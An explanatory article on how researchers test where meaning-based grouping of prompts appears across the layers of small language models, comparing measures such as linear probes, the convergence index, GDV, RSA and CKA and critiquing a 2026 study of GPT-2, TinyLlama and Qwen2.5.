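# Where semantic structure appears across the layers of small language models, and how it is tested

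## What does it mean for meaning to take shape at a layer?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. It does this by computing long lists of numbers (vectors) and revising them in a fixed series of steps (layers). Texts with similar meanings often end up with similar vectors. Researchers can copy out the vectors at every layer to test where this similarity appears and whether it comes from meaning or from something simpler, such as shared words. Much of this work uses small language models, which have up to about 3 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). A common starting point is GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 with about 117 million parameters.

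### One prompt through GPT-2 Small

GPT-2's tokeniser cuts the prompt "The cat slept" into three tokens, the units the model works with, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. According to the *GPT-2* documentation from Hugging Face, a distributor of open models and the software to run them, the tokeniser treats a space as part of the token that follows it. "Cat" at the start of a prompt is therefore a different token from "cat" in the middle of a sentence.

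The embedding layer looks up each token in a table and returns a vector of 768 numbers. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. At this point, the vector for "cat" does not depend on the words around it.

The vectors then pass through twelve transformer layers, each with two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then mixes their transformed vectors in those proportions. Attention runs only backwards because GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, so the vector for "slept" can include information from "cat", but not the other way round. The feed-forward block (often called the "MLP") works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers into a larger set, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768.

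Neither block replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it. Leaving out a rescaling step before each block, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the update in a form equivalent to

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $h_l$ is the token's vector after layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. The vector after layer 8 is thus the original embedding plus sixteen additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and point out that the stream does no processing of its own. Its value for one token after a given layer is a hidden state.

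After layer 12, the model multiplies the hidden state of "slept" by one more matrix to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers usually expect prompts about cats and prompts about dogs to have similar hidden states because cats and dogs appear in similar sentences with similar continuations, although nothing in this procedure requires it.

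### From a prompt to one vector per layer

The Hugging Face software can return every hidden state, with one array for the embeddings and one for each layer. For "The cat slept", it returns thirteen arrays, each with three rows of 768 numbers. Prompts differ in length, so to compare them a researcher has to reduce each prompt's rows to a single vector.

Mean pooling averages the rows. The main alternative keeps only the last token's row, because only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) shows this with a three-token example. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) makes the most direct claim that prompts group by meaning across the layers of the small models GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. It uses mean pooling for most prompts, to get vectors that depend less on position and treat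 short and long prompts alike, and the last content token for single-word concepts. In short prompts, mean pooling can give a lot of weight to an uninformative token. A third of the average for "The cat slept" comes from the vector for "The", which holds nothing about cats or sleeping.

Averaging over tokens also changes the distances between prompts. In "The cat slept" and "The cat ate", the vectors for "The" and "cat" are identical at every layer because attention runs only backwards, so the two averages differ by exactly one third of the difference at the last token. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) checked this on 5,030 pairs of prompts that differed only in a final yes or no. The pooled difference and the last-token difference pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and the last-token difference was larger by a factor equal to the number of tokens.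 If the prompts had fifteen tokens instead of three, the same change at the end would move the average only a fifth as far. A raw distance between pooled vectors therefore partly reflects prompt length.

The choice of pooling rule matters more for some concepts than for others. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The score was the chance that a classifier ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. Keeping the last token scored 0.764 on average and the best rule scored 0.780, but the gap widened to between 0.04 and 0.11 on moderately difficult concepts. Most of the passages were 300–500 tokens long, while Pandey and colleagues used prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, so these results may not apply to their prompts.

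Models also differ in their number of layers. GPT-2 Small has 12, TinyLlama has 22 and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28. To compare them, researchers use relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total, so layer 6 of GPT-2 Small corresponds to layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some evidence supports this. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, though this is only one pair of models from one family. Relative depth is also a coarse measure for models with few layers, since a single layer of GPT-2 Small covers 8% of the depth. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) looked for the best layer from which to read whether an answer was correct, and found it at 56% of the depth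 in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B and at about 65% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These two results are less than two Llama layers apart.

### Four claims about a layer

Suppose a study reports that prompts about animals form a semantic group at layer 8. This might mean that a classifier can identify the animal prompts from their layer-8 vectors, that those vectors lie close together, that layer 8 brought them together, or that later layers use the grouping. People confuse these claims, and the variety of measures in the literature makes this easy to do. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that some layer-by-layer studies measure what a classifier can predict, while others measure similarity scores or geometric quantities.

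To test whether a category is decodable, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the hidden states of labelled prompts and then score it on new ones. The new prompts are essential because, with 30 training prompts and 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always split the training prompts perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend also training the probe on random labels and reporting how far the accuracy on the real labels exceeds that baseline.

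Even a sound probe score may not show at which layer meaning takes shape. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used a probe to distinguish tasks in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, and got 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. The tasks were so easy to separate that the scores could not show where anything took shape.

Testing whether a category's vectors lie close together requires comparing distances. One such measure, the convergence index, is the mean distance from a group to outsiders minus the mean distance within the group. A category can be almost perfectly decodable and still have a very small convergence index. Imagine two groups of 768-dimensional vectors that vary at random, with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and whose centres are 4 units apart. A probe that finds the direction between the centres will classify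 about 98% of the vectors correctly. Yet two members of the same group are typically about 39.2 units apart, and two members of different groups about 39.4, so the category accounts for very little of where the vectors lie. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes the same point with a speech model, from which probes recovered the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sounds with 70.3%. Those scores show that both kinds of information are available, but not which of them shapes the vectors more.

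Neither test identifies the layer that produced the arrangement. As Elhage and colleagues explain, whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a grouping at layer 8 may have been produced by layer 2 or already present in the embeddings. Henry (2026) similarly argues in *The Concept Allocation Zone* that the "best layer" for a concept shows where it is most legible, not how it got there. A layer could also tighten the animal group without adding anything about animals, by removing other differences between the prompts.

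To find out what layer 8 contributed, a researcher can subtract the hidden state before it from the one after it and check whether the difference separates the groups. The researcher can also skip the layer, passing its input straight on, and see whether the grouping weakens. Csordás and colleagues used both techniques on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to study how layers depend on one another, which a plot of closeness against depth would not reveal. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network disturbed the later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, although the late layers still mattered for predicting the next token.

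Researchers use causal interventions to test whether later layers use the grouping. They change a hidden state and observe whether the output changes as predicted. The results can differ between models even when probe results are similar. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied how four models encode the relation between a thing and its category, and found that the relation was decodable in all of them. Changes along the relevant directions had a fair amount of influence on the words Llama 3.2 3B predicted, but often had little influence in Qwen3 14B. Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found hidden states that affected the answer even though probes could decode the count from them only poorly.

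*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding, on which a pattern of activity represents a property only if the system uses the information in it to perform its task. By this standard, neither probes nor distances would be enough to show that a model represents the category "animal". Pandey and colleagues describe their findings as observational and leave the causal question to later work.

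### What "semantic" covers

The word "semantic" is loose too, and often refers to the meaning of single words. Pandey and colleagues measured grouping with ten prompts each about animals, vehicles and emotions. Categories like these may be grouped before any transformer layer runs, since the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" could already be similar. The layers then change this starting point in complex ways. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes identify the exact token most easily in the earliest layers and least easily around the middle of the network, but it notes that the wording may still influence the vectors there.

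Sentence meaning depends on how the words combine. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same five tokens and fill the same five positions, so in GPT-2 their mean-pooled vectors at the embedding layer are identical. Any difference between them has to come from the transformer layers. A signal that grows with depth is therefore much more informative here than it is for lists of animals. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that a signal for whether a statement is coherent was weak or absent at the embedding layer, grew with depth, and best predicted the model's own verdict at layers 17 and 18. Its author declines to conclude that the model represents impossibility, since the signal may reflect something vaguer, that the statement resists an ordinary reading.

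Other studies group prompts by task. Pandey and colleagues also compare analogies and multi-step reasoning problems with small changes of wording, and the Chameleon probe separated tasks as well. Prompts for different tasks usually differ in format and vocabulary, which makes them easy to tell apart for reasons that have little to do with meaning. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) instead score each layer by how useful its vectors are for 32 text-embedding tasks, and find that intermediate layers tend to outperform the final one. This is a good reason to take features from the middle of a network, but it doesn't establish whether animal prompts cluster there.

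### Why researchers use small models

The main reason is cost. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen2.5-1.5B takes up about 3 GB of memory, and a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB. Pandey and colleagues ran all three of their models on one consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3090 with 24 GB, and extracted the hidden states for 150 prompts in under four hours. Storage is hardly a constraint. One pooled vector per layer for 150 prompts in GPT-2 Small comes to about 6 MB. (The paper gives a figure of about 0.8 GB, which is hard to square with its statement that it saves only the pooled vectors.)

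Low compute per run matters because the controls multiply the work. To check whether a grouping is real, a researcher has to repeat the measurement with shuffled labels, an untrained network and preferably different prompts, and anyone who doubts the result needs to be able to do the same. This requires access to the weights, which rules out models that a company offers only through an API. Memory also limits the choice, even for well-equipped groups. Csordás and colleagues used Qwen2.5 for their layer-matching experiment because the Llama models were too big. However, findings at 1.5 billion parameters may not hold for much larger systems, and Pandey and colleagues warn that the layers at which their effects appear could shift in models of 70 billion parameters or more.

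## How is the grouping of prompts by meaning measured?

The common measures can be worked out by hand on a small hypothetical example. It has four prompts, two about animals and two about vehicles, and each prompt has one pooled vector at every layer. At layer A, the four vectors form the corners of a rectangle. The animal vectors are 1 unit apart, at the ends of one short side, and the vehicle vectors are at the ends of the opposite side. The long sides measure 1.875 and the diagonals 2.125. Real hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, and real studies use more prompts.

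Suppose each prompt's vector points the same way at layer B as at layer A but is three times as long. The distances between the vectors triple, but their arrangement stays the same. A measure of this arrangement should therefore give both layers the same score, but some of the measures in use do not.

### Comparing distances

The convergence index of a group at layer $l$ is

$$CI(l) = D_{\text{between}}(l) - D_{\text{within}}(l)$$

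Here $D_{\text{within}}$ is the mean straight-line distance between members, and $D_{\text{between}}$ is the mean straight-line distance between members and outsiders, both taken over all pairs. A positive index means that members are closer to each other, on average, than to outsiders. An index near zero means that the two average distances are about the same.

At layer A, the animals are 1 apart and the average distance between an animal and a vehicle is 2, so the index, which is the difference between these distances, is 1. At layer B, the two distances are 3 and 6, so the index is 3. A plot of the index against depth would show it tripling between the two layers, even though the arrangement is the same and only its scale differs.

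Pandey and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling every vector to length 1 before they compute the index. They mention this step in their results section but don't include it in their formula, so anyone who worked from the formula alone would get different curves. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ are $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$ apart, which is at most 2, so the index lies between −2 and 2. After scaling, the index depends only on the vectors' directions, so it can be affected by anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions whatever the input.

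The index also depends on which prompts are outside the category, because the formula counts every vector outside it. Animal prompts probably lie further from arithmetic problems than from prompts about vehicles, so adding arithmetic problems to the comparison would raise the index even if the animal vectors stayed the same.

Another way to remove the effect of scale comes from Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*. Their generalised discrimination value (GDV) first rescales each dimension to have mean 0 and standard deviation ½ across all the prompts. For two groups it is then

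$$GDV = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left(\bar{D}_{\text{within}} - \bar{D}_{\text{between}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\bar{D}_{\text{within}}$ is the average over both groups. The order of subtraction is the reverse of the convergence index, so lower values mean better separation. Shuffled labels give about 0 and clearly separate groups approach −1. In their own two-dimensional demonstration, two compact clouds of points scored −0.72 and two overlapping clouds −0.14.

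The rectangle scores −0.15 at both layers, about the same as the overlapping clouds, even though its two groups are well apart. This is because the rescaling makes both sides 1 unit long at either layer, which turns the rectangle into a square. It would do the same to a rectangle 100 units long. The GDV is meant to ignore the overall size of the vectors, but it also ignores how much larger the differences are in one dimension than in another.

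### Dividing by the spread

Henry instead divides the distance between the two group centres by the typical spread within the groups. This normalised separation is

$$S(l) = \frac{\left\|\bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B\right\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

where $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$ are the centres at layer $l$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ adds up a group's variance over all dimensions. A high value means that the centres are far apart compared with the scatter around them. In the rectangle, the centres are 1.875 apart and each vector lies half a unit from its own centre, so $S$ is 1.875 / 0.5 = 3.75. At layer B it is 5.625 / 1.5, which is also 3.75.

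The formula resembles Fisher's criterion, a classic measure of how well a single direction separates two groups. Fisher's criterion projects every vector onto a direction $w$ and compares the gap between the groups with their spread along that direction alone:

$$J(w) = \frac{\left(w \cdot (\bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B)\right)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_A w + w^\top \Sigma_B w}$$

In one dimension, the two measures always give the same ranking of cases by separation, because $S^2 = 2J$. With more dimensions, $S$ also includes spread unrelated to the difference between the groups. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, used the one-dimensional version to compare how much attention a given word receives in different types of sentence.

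Two layers can therefore have the same $S$ but differ greatly in how easily a classifier separates the groups. Suppose two bell-shaped groups have centres 2 units apart along the horizontal axis, and each has a total variance of 2. $S$ is 1.41 regardless of how the variance is divided between the axes. The best classifier is right about 77% of the time if 1.9 of the variance is horizontal, because the groups overlap, but 99.9% of the time if only 0.1 is horizontal. Henry acknowledges this limitation and notes that it applies to real hidden states, in which a few dimensions with very large variance can dominate the denominator of $S$.

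A measure that used the full covariance matrix would avoid this, but for 768 dimensions a researcher would have to estimate 295,296 separate numbers from the prompts. Ten prompts per group are far too few for that, and the resulting matrix has no inverse, so the measure can't be calculated. $S$ is a reasonable compromise for small prompt sets if it is not treated as a measure of how well a classifier could do.

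$S$ also cannot distinguish two groups that share a centre, even if one is compact and the other diffuse, or if they vary in different directions. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) handles this by reporting two scores for each pair of concepts, one for the centres and one for the covariances.

### Correlating two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. For a language model, the researcher tabulates the distance between every pair of prompts at a layer, makes a second table of the distances a hypothesis predicts, and correlates the two tables. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend a rank correlation, since a hypothesis usually predicts which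 pairs are further apart but not by how much.

The simplest hypothesis about categories predicts a distance of 0 between two prompts from the same group and 1 between two from different groups. The rectangle's six pairs of prompts have observed distances of 1, 1, 1.875, 1.875, 2.125 and 2.125, and predicted distances of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Spearman's rank correlation between the observed and predicted distances is 0.87. Kendall's $\tau_A$, which is based on how many pairs of distances have the same order in both lists, is only 0.53.

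Every between-group distance is larger than every within-group distance, but neither coefficient reaches 1 because the category table predicts ties where the real distances differ. For three groups of ten prompts, a category table cannot score above 0.43 on $\tau_A$. Nili and colleagues still prefer $\tau_A$ for comparing a category table with a more detailed one, because the other coefficients tend to favour the cruder table. Whether a study's correlation is high therefore depends on which coefficient it used.

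RSA uses only ranks, so a wider gap does not raise the score. Lengthening the rectangle's long sides to 100 would leave both correlations unchanged.

RSA's main advantage is that it can test graded hypotheses against each other. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether models treat one-digit and two-digit numbers as separate categories. It compared the distances between hidden states for the numbers 4 to 20, in six models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, with five tables of predicted distances. One table contained only the difference between the numbers' logarithms. Another added a fixed amount whenever one number had one digit and the other had two.

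The table with the boundary fitted better at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models, but sometimes only slightly. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its highest correlation was 0.940, compared with 0.921 for the table without the boundary, which has no categories. A high correlation with a category table is therefore weak evidence for categories until the researcher has also tested a plausible alternative table.

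### Training a linear probe

A linear probe for animals against vehicles learns a weight for each dimension, $w$, and a constant, $b$. For a hidden state $h$ it returns

$$p(\text{animal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and its guess is "animal" when this exceeds one half. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the prompts into, say, five parts, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. The score is the average accuracy on the held-out prompts. With two groups of equal size, guessing gives 50%.

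*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method to track linear separability across a network's layers. In the networks it examined, separability rose steadily with depth, which the paper attributed to training the last layer to separate the classes. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which does not require the last layer to separate animals from vehicles, so there is less reason to expect a steady rise in them.

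Because probes can memorise their training data, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses a version of the random-label baseline that Barez and colleagues recommend. It gives each word form a random label and calculates selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

### Comparing whole layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) answers a different question, which is whether two layers, or two models, arrange the same prompts in a similar way. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put the vectors from one layer in the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from the other in $Y$, subtract the average from each column, and in the simplest version compute

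$$CKA(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 when one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. The two layers may have different widths, so the measure also works between GPT-2 Small and TinyLlama.

CKA doesn't use category labels, so a score of 0.95 between layers 7 and 8 could occur whether animals group tightly in both layers or in neither. A researcher could score a category by replacing $Y$ with a table of labels, but the result would be a version of RSA that uses dot products instead of ranks.

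Small prompt sets also inflate CKA. If $X$ and $Y$ contain only independent random numbers, with 30 prompts and 768 dimensions, CKA is still about 0.96. With so few prompts and so many dimensions, all the random vectors are almost equally far apart in both matrices, so the two arrangements look alike. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses corrections for this kind of bias.

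Kornblith and colleagues prove a related limit for measures that stay the same under any reversible linear change to the vectors, including stretching some dimensions more than others. When there are at least as many dimensions as prompts, such a measure normally gives every layer the same score. Pandey and colleagues had 150 prompts and at least 768 dimensions, well within this range. The limit doesn't apply to CKA because its score stays the same only under rotation and uniform scaling.

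### Which measures notice the change of scale?

The table gives each measure's value for the rectangle at both layers. The probe's values are for a hypothetical larger set of prompts that fall close to the same four corners.

| Measure | Layer A | Layer B | Needs groups or a predicted table | Trains a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence index, as written | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
| Convergence index on vectors of length 1 | unchanged | unchanged | yes | no |
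| Distance between centres | 1.875 | 5.625 | yes | no |
| GDV | −0.15 | −0.15 | yes | no |
| Normalised separation $S$ | 3.75 | 3.75 | yes | no |
| RSA with a category table (Spearman) | 0.87 | 0.87 | yes | no |
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | yes | yes |
| CKA with layer A | 1 | 1 | no | no |

A uniform change of scale affects only the convergence index as written and the plain distance between centres. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that such a change does not affect CKA when the formula divides by the size of each table, or RSA when it turns distances into ranks.

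In principle, the length of the vectors makes no difference to the probe. If they are three times as long at layer B as at layer A, dividing the probe's weights by three gives exactly the same guesses. But most software penalises large weights to limit memorising. Longer vectors need smaller weights, which are penalised less, so the same settings can produce a slightly different probe at layer B. Rescaling each dimension before training removes the difference.

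### When a probe and the distances disagree

A probe can tell two groups apart even when distance measures show almost no separation between them. In the earlier example of two groups of 768-dimensional vectors, which a probe could tell apart about 98% of the time, the normalised separation is only 0.14, and the GDV is about −0.004 if the gap is spread evenly over the dimensions. The results differ because the probe gives heavy weight to the one direction that separates the groups, while the distance measures add up the variation in every direction.

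Liu and Wu found something similar in BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. They collected 800 sentences from fiction in four grammatical patterns, such as "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top". From layer 2 onwards, probes identified the pattern with over 90% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The best GDV was only about −0.072, at layer 4. They describe the clusters at this layer as maximally separated, which is true relative to the other layers, but the value is much closer to that of shuffled labels than to that of clear separation. The wording may also have made the probes' task easier, since every sentence of the "fought his way" type contains "way".

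A probe can also divide data that have no clusters, because it is trained with labels. If animal prompts were spread evenly along a line from the smallest animal to the largest, with the left half labelled "small" and the right half "large", a probe would separate the halves almost perfectly, though there is no gap between them. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) makes the same point about image models.

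The distance measures fail here too. Two "small" animals are on average 1/6 apart, and a "small" and a "large" one are 1/2 apart. The convergence index is 0.33, and the between-group distance is three times the within-group distance, compared with twice in the rectangle. Normalised separation is 3.46. A positive convergence index shows that members of a group are closer to each other than to outsiders, but it doesn't show that the group forms a separate cluster, which a researcher can establish only by looking for a gap.

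The measures can also disagree in the opposite way. Suppose a compact group of animal prompts sits in the middle of a ring of prompts about other things. The animals are much closer to each other than to the ring, so the convergence index is high. But no straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe does poorly, and their centres coincide, so normalised separation is zero. A probe that can draw curved boundaries would separate the groups, which is one reason *Model Internal Sleuthing* trained a small neural network alongside its linear probe.

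In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) report a real case of rising distance and falling accuracy. They ran 20 ordinary sentences and 20 idioms through Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. In Llama, both the probe's accuracy and the distance between the centres rose, and at its best the probe classified 39 of the 40 sentences correctly. In Gemma, accuracy fell from a high of 85% at the input to close to chance by the end, while the distance mostly grew until it dropped at the last step.

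Bollepally and colleagues suggest that Gemma may still hold the distinction in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A simpler explanation, as in the scaling example, is that Gemma's vectors grow with depth. The researchers did not divide the distance by the spread, so the distance can grow with the vectors even as the groups overlap more. They also kept only the 15 dimensions that contributed most to the overall variation at each layer, out of 1,152 in Gemma. The distances at different layers therefore compare different dimensions, and the distinction may remain in dimensions the probe never received. Reporting normalised separation and the results of a probe on the full vectors would help decide between these explanations.

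Some studies treat the disagreement as informative and report both kinds of measure from the start. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both a linear classifier and the GDV. *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) tests separately whether a probe can recover the language and whether neighbouring vectors share a language.

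### Are distance measures "probe-free"?

Pandey and colleagues present their measures as a "probe-free" alternative. They object that probing requires the analyst to decide in advance what to look for, and say their framework needs neither that decision nor labelled data.

The convergence index trains no classifier, so there is no need to hold prompts back for testing and no risk that a probe memorises them. Schilling and colleagues also argue that a probe's accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the layer. They call the result a distortion of the network, which overstates the problem for probes trained on copied hidden states, because training these probes doesn't change the model's weights. Distance measures also depend on choices, including the pooling rule, the type of distance and whether to rescale the vectors.

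The claim that no labels are needed is wrong for the convergence index. Its formula starts from a category, and Pandey and colleagues chose the categories and the prompts. A probe would need the same labels. If the model grouped these prompts by some other property, such as how common the words are, neither method would reveal it unless somebody tested for that property. The claim fits their other measures better. For instance, the length and curvature of a prompt's path through the layers can be computed without categories, although comparing them between types of prompt still requires them.

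Other studies have reduced this dependence on chosen categories. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* finds clusters without labels, then checks how well they match the known classes. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-made table in RSA with one based on the model's own behaviour. They showed eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters a cue word and 16 candidates, asked for the two most closely related to the cue, and repeated this until they had a table of similarities for 5,000 nouns. They then compared this table with the hidden states at each layer. This method needs no predefined categories, though the researchers still chose the nouns and the task.

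Every method's result depends on the prompts. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) points out that hand-written prompts fix many features that the researcher never declares, such as length and surrounding words, and that the result depends on all of them. Wilam's study of how neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter code model respond to Python constructs generates prompts from a written list of such features, at the rates found in real code. It then draws a second set of prompts from the same list and uses the disagreement between the two results as its unit of noise. A study with ten animal prompts could run a similar check with little work by writing ten new ones and recomputing the convergence index.

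## What did the 2026 study of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 report?

In a June 2026 study, Pandey and colleagues treat a prompt's pooled vectors, ordered from the embeddings to the last layer, as a path. Their main result is that prompts about animals, vehicles and emotions cluster by category in the second half of all three models. They also report that paths bend more for reasoning problems than for simple phrases, that the two senses of an ambiguous word move apart with depth, and that all three models go through the same three phases. The results agree closely across the models, but several of the numbers are inconsistent with each other, and one figure caption contains the words "mock data".

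### Models, prompts and controls

The hidden states have 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, 2,048 in TinyLlama and 1,536 in Qwen2.5. The 150 prompts come in five families of 30, each with its own prediction.

| Family | Examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic categories | "cat", "ferry", "grief" | The convergence index rises in the middle to late layers |
| Lexical variations | "cat", "a small cat" | Different wordings become more alike with depth |
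| Analogies | "hot is to cold as fast is to" | Paths bend more than for lexical variations |
| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | Paths bend the most |
| Ambiguous words | "The bat flew at night", "He swung the bat hard" | The two senses separate at a consistent depth |

Only the first family of prompts tests grouping by category, so the main result rests on 30 prompts. Pandey and colleagues describe their prompts as 5 to 15 tokens long, but the published examples from this family are all single words. One reasoning problem, about how A compares with C, has at least 18 tokens, since it contains sixteen words and two full stops.

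For the lexical variations, the researchers define stability as the cosine similarity between a prompt and a reworded version of it at each layer. They planned to use this measure to check that the category result was not a by-product of similar prompts, but they report no values for it.

The study's account of pooling is also inconsistent. Its exception for single-word concepts is missing from its definition of a path and from its description of how the vectors were saved. In GPT-2, averaging and taking the last token give the same vector for a one-token word. In TinyLlama they may not, because its tokeniser by default puts a start marker before every prompt. Averaging would then mix the vector for "cat" with the start marker's vector, which is identical for every prompt, and this would make the averaged vectors for all prompts more similar.

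As controls, the researchers recompute the convergence index with shuffled labels, run the prompts through untrained networks with random weights, shuffle the order of the layers before computing their measures, and redraw their two-dimensional plots with three projection methods. They compute all the numerical results from the full vectors, not from the plots. They compare groups with the Mann–Whitney U test, which works on ranks, and get 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means recomputing a result on random resamples of the data, here 10,000 of them.

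### Categories draw together late

The convergence index is near zero in the early layers and climbs steeply from about the middle of each network. Averaged over the three categories, the peaks are 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. With shuffled labels, the highest values are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02. Pandey and colleagues also give the peak for each category:

| Category | GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | TinyLlama (22 layers) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) |
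|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.43 at layer 9 | 0.61 at layer 18 | 0.55 at layer 24 |
| Vehicles | 0.38 at layer 9 | 0.55 at layer 17 | 0.50 at layer 23 |
| Emotions | 0.41 at layer 10 | 0.57 at layer 19 | 0.53 at layer 24 |

These are large values for vectors of length 1, which can be at most 2 apart. In the earlier example of two random groups that a probe could distinguish about 98% of the time, the index on vectors of length 1 would be only about 0.007. Gaps this large require vectors that point in clearly different directions, which anisotropy makes less likely.

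All nine peaks lie between 75% and 86% of the depth. Pandey and colleagues place most of the semantic computation between one quarter and three quarters of the depth, but seven of the nine peaks come later, in the layers they associate with preparing the output. Their claim could still be consistent with these peaks if most of the rise happens before the three-quarter mark. They also call the rise monotonic, which can't be right for an index that peaks at layer 9 of 12.

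It is unclear which prompts count as outsiders. Under the formula, the outsiders for the animals are all 140 other prompts, but the description of the categories suggests a comparison with only the 20 prompts about vehicles and emotions. Most of the other 120 prompts are phrases or sentences, so including them could raise the index just because their form differs from that of the animal prompts.

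The researchers report p < 0.001 but do not specify whether the test compares prompts or pairs of prompts. Ten animals form 45 pairs, and each animal appears in nine of them, so treating the pairs as independent would overstate the evidence. The 95% intervals for the nine peaks all extend exactly 0.04 on either side. Rounding to two decimals makes some matches likely, but nine identical widths are odd because bootstrap intervals depend on the scatter in the data, which should differ between categories and models.

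Pandey and colleagues describe the categories as converging into "attractor basins". An attractor is a state that nearby states move towards, so the natural test is to push a hidden state off its path and see whether later layers bring it back. Pandey's team did not displace any hidden states. Fernando (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested the stability of paths by moving hidden states to other points, and reported attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, whereas Pandey's team places it in the middle and late ones. The convergence index can rise because the animals move closer together, or because they stay put and the outsiders move away. Reporting the two average distances separately would show which happened.

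### Paths bend more for reasoning problems

The researchers measure curvature as the angle by which a path turns at each layer. If $v_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$ is the step that takes the pooled vector into layer $l$, the turn is

$$\kappa_l = \arccos\left(\frac{v_l \cdot v_{l+1}}{\|v_l\|\,\|v_{l+1}\|}\right)$$

A straight path has a curvature of 0, and a right-angled turn has a curvature of 90°, or 1.57 radians. A prompt's score is the average curvature along its path.

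Reasoning problems have the highest average curvature, at 0.78 radians in GPT-2, 0.83 in TinyLlama and 0.71 in Qwen2.5 (41° to 48°). Lexical variations have the lowest, at 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27 (15° to 18°). Analogies, ambiguous words and categories fall in between, in descending order. Total path length gives the same ranking if ambiguous words are excluded. In untrained networks, these types of input differ by less than 0.05 radians. Pandey and colleagues conclude that curvature tracks how demanding a task is. They hypothesize that it could flag difficult inputs without a trained probe.

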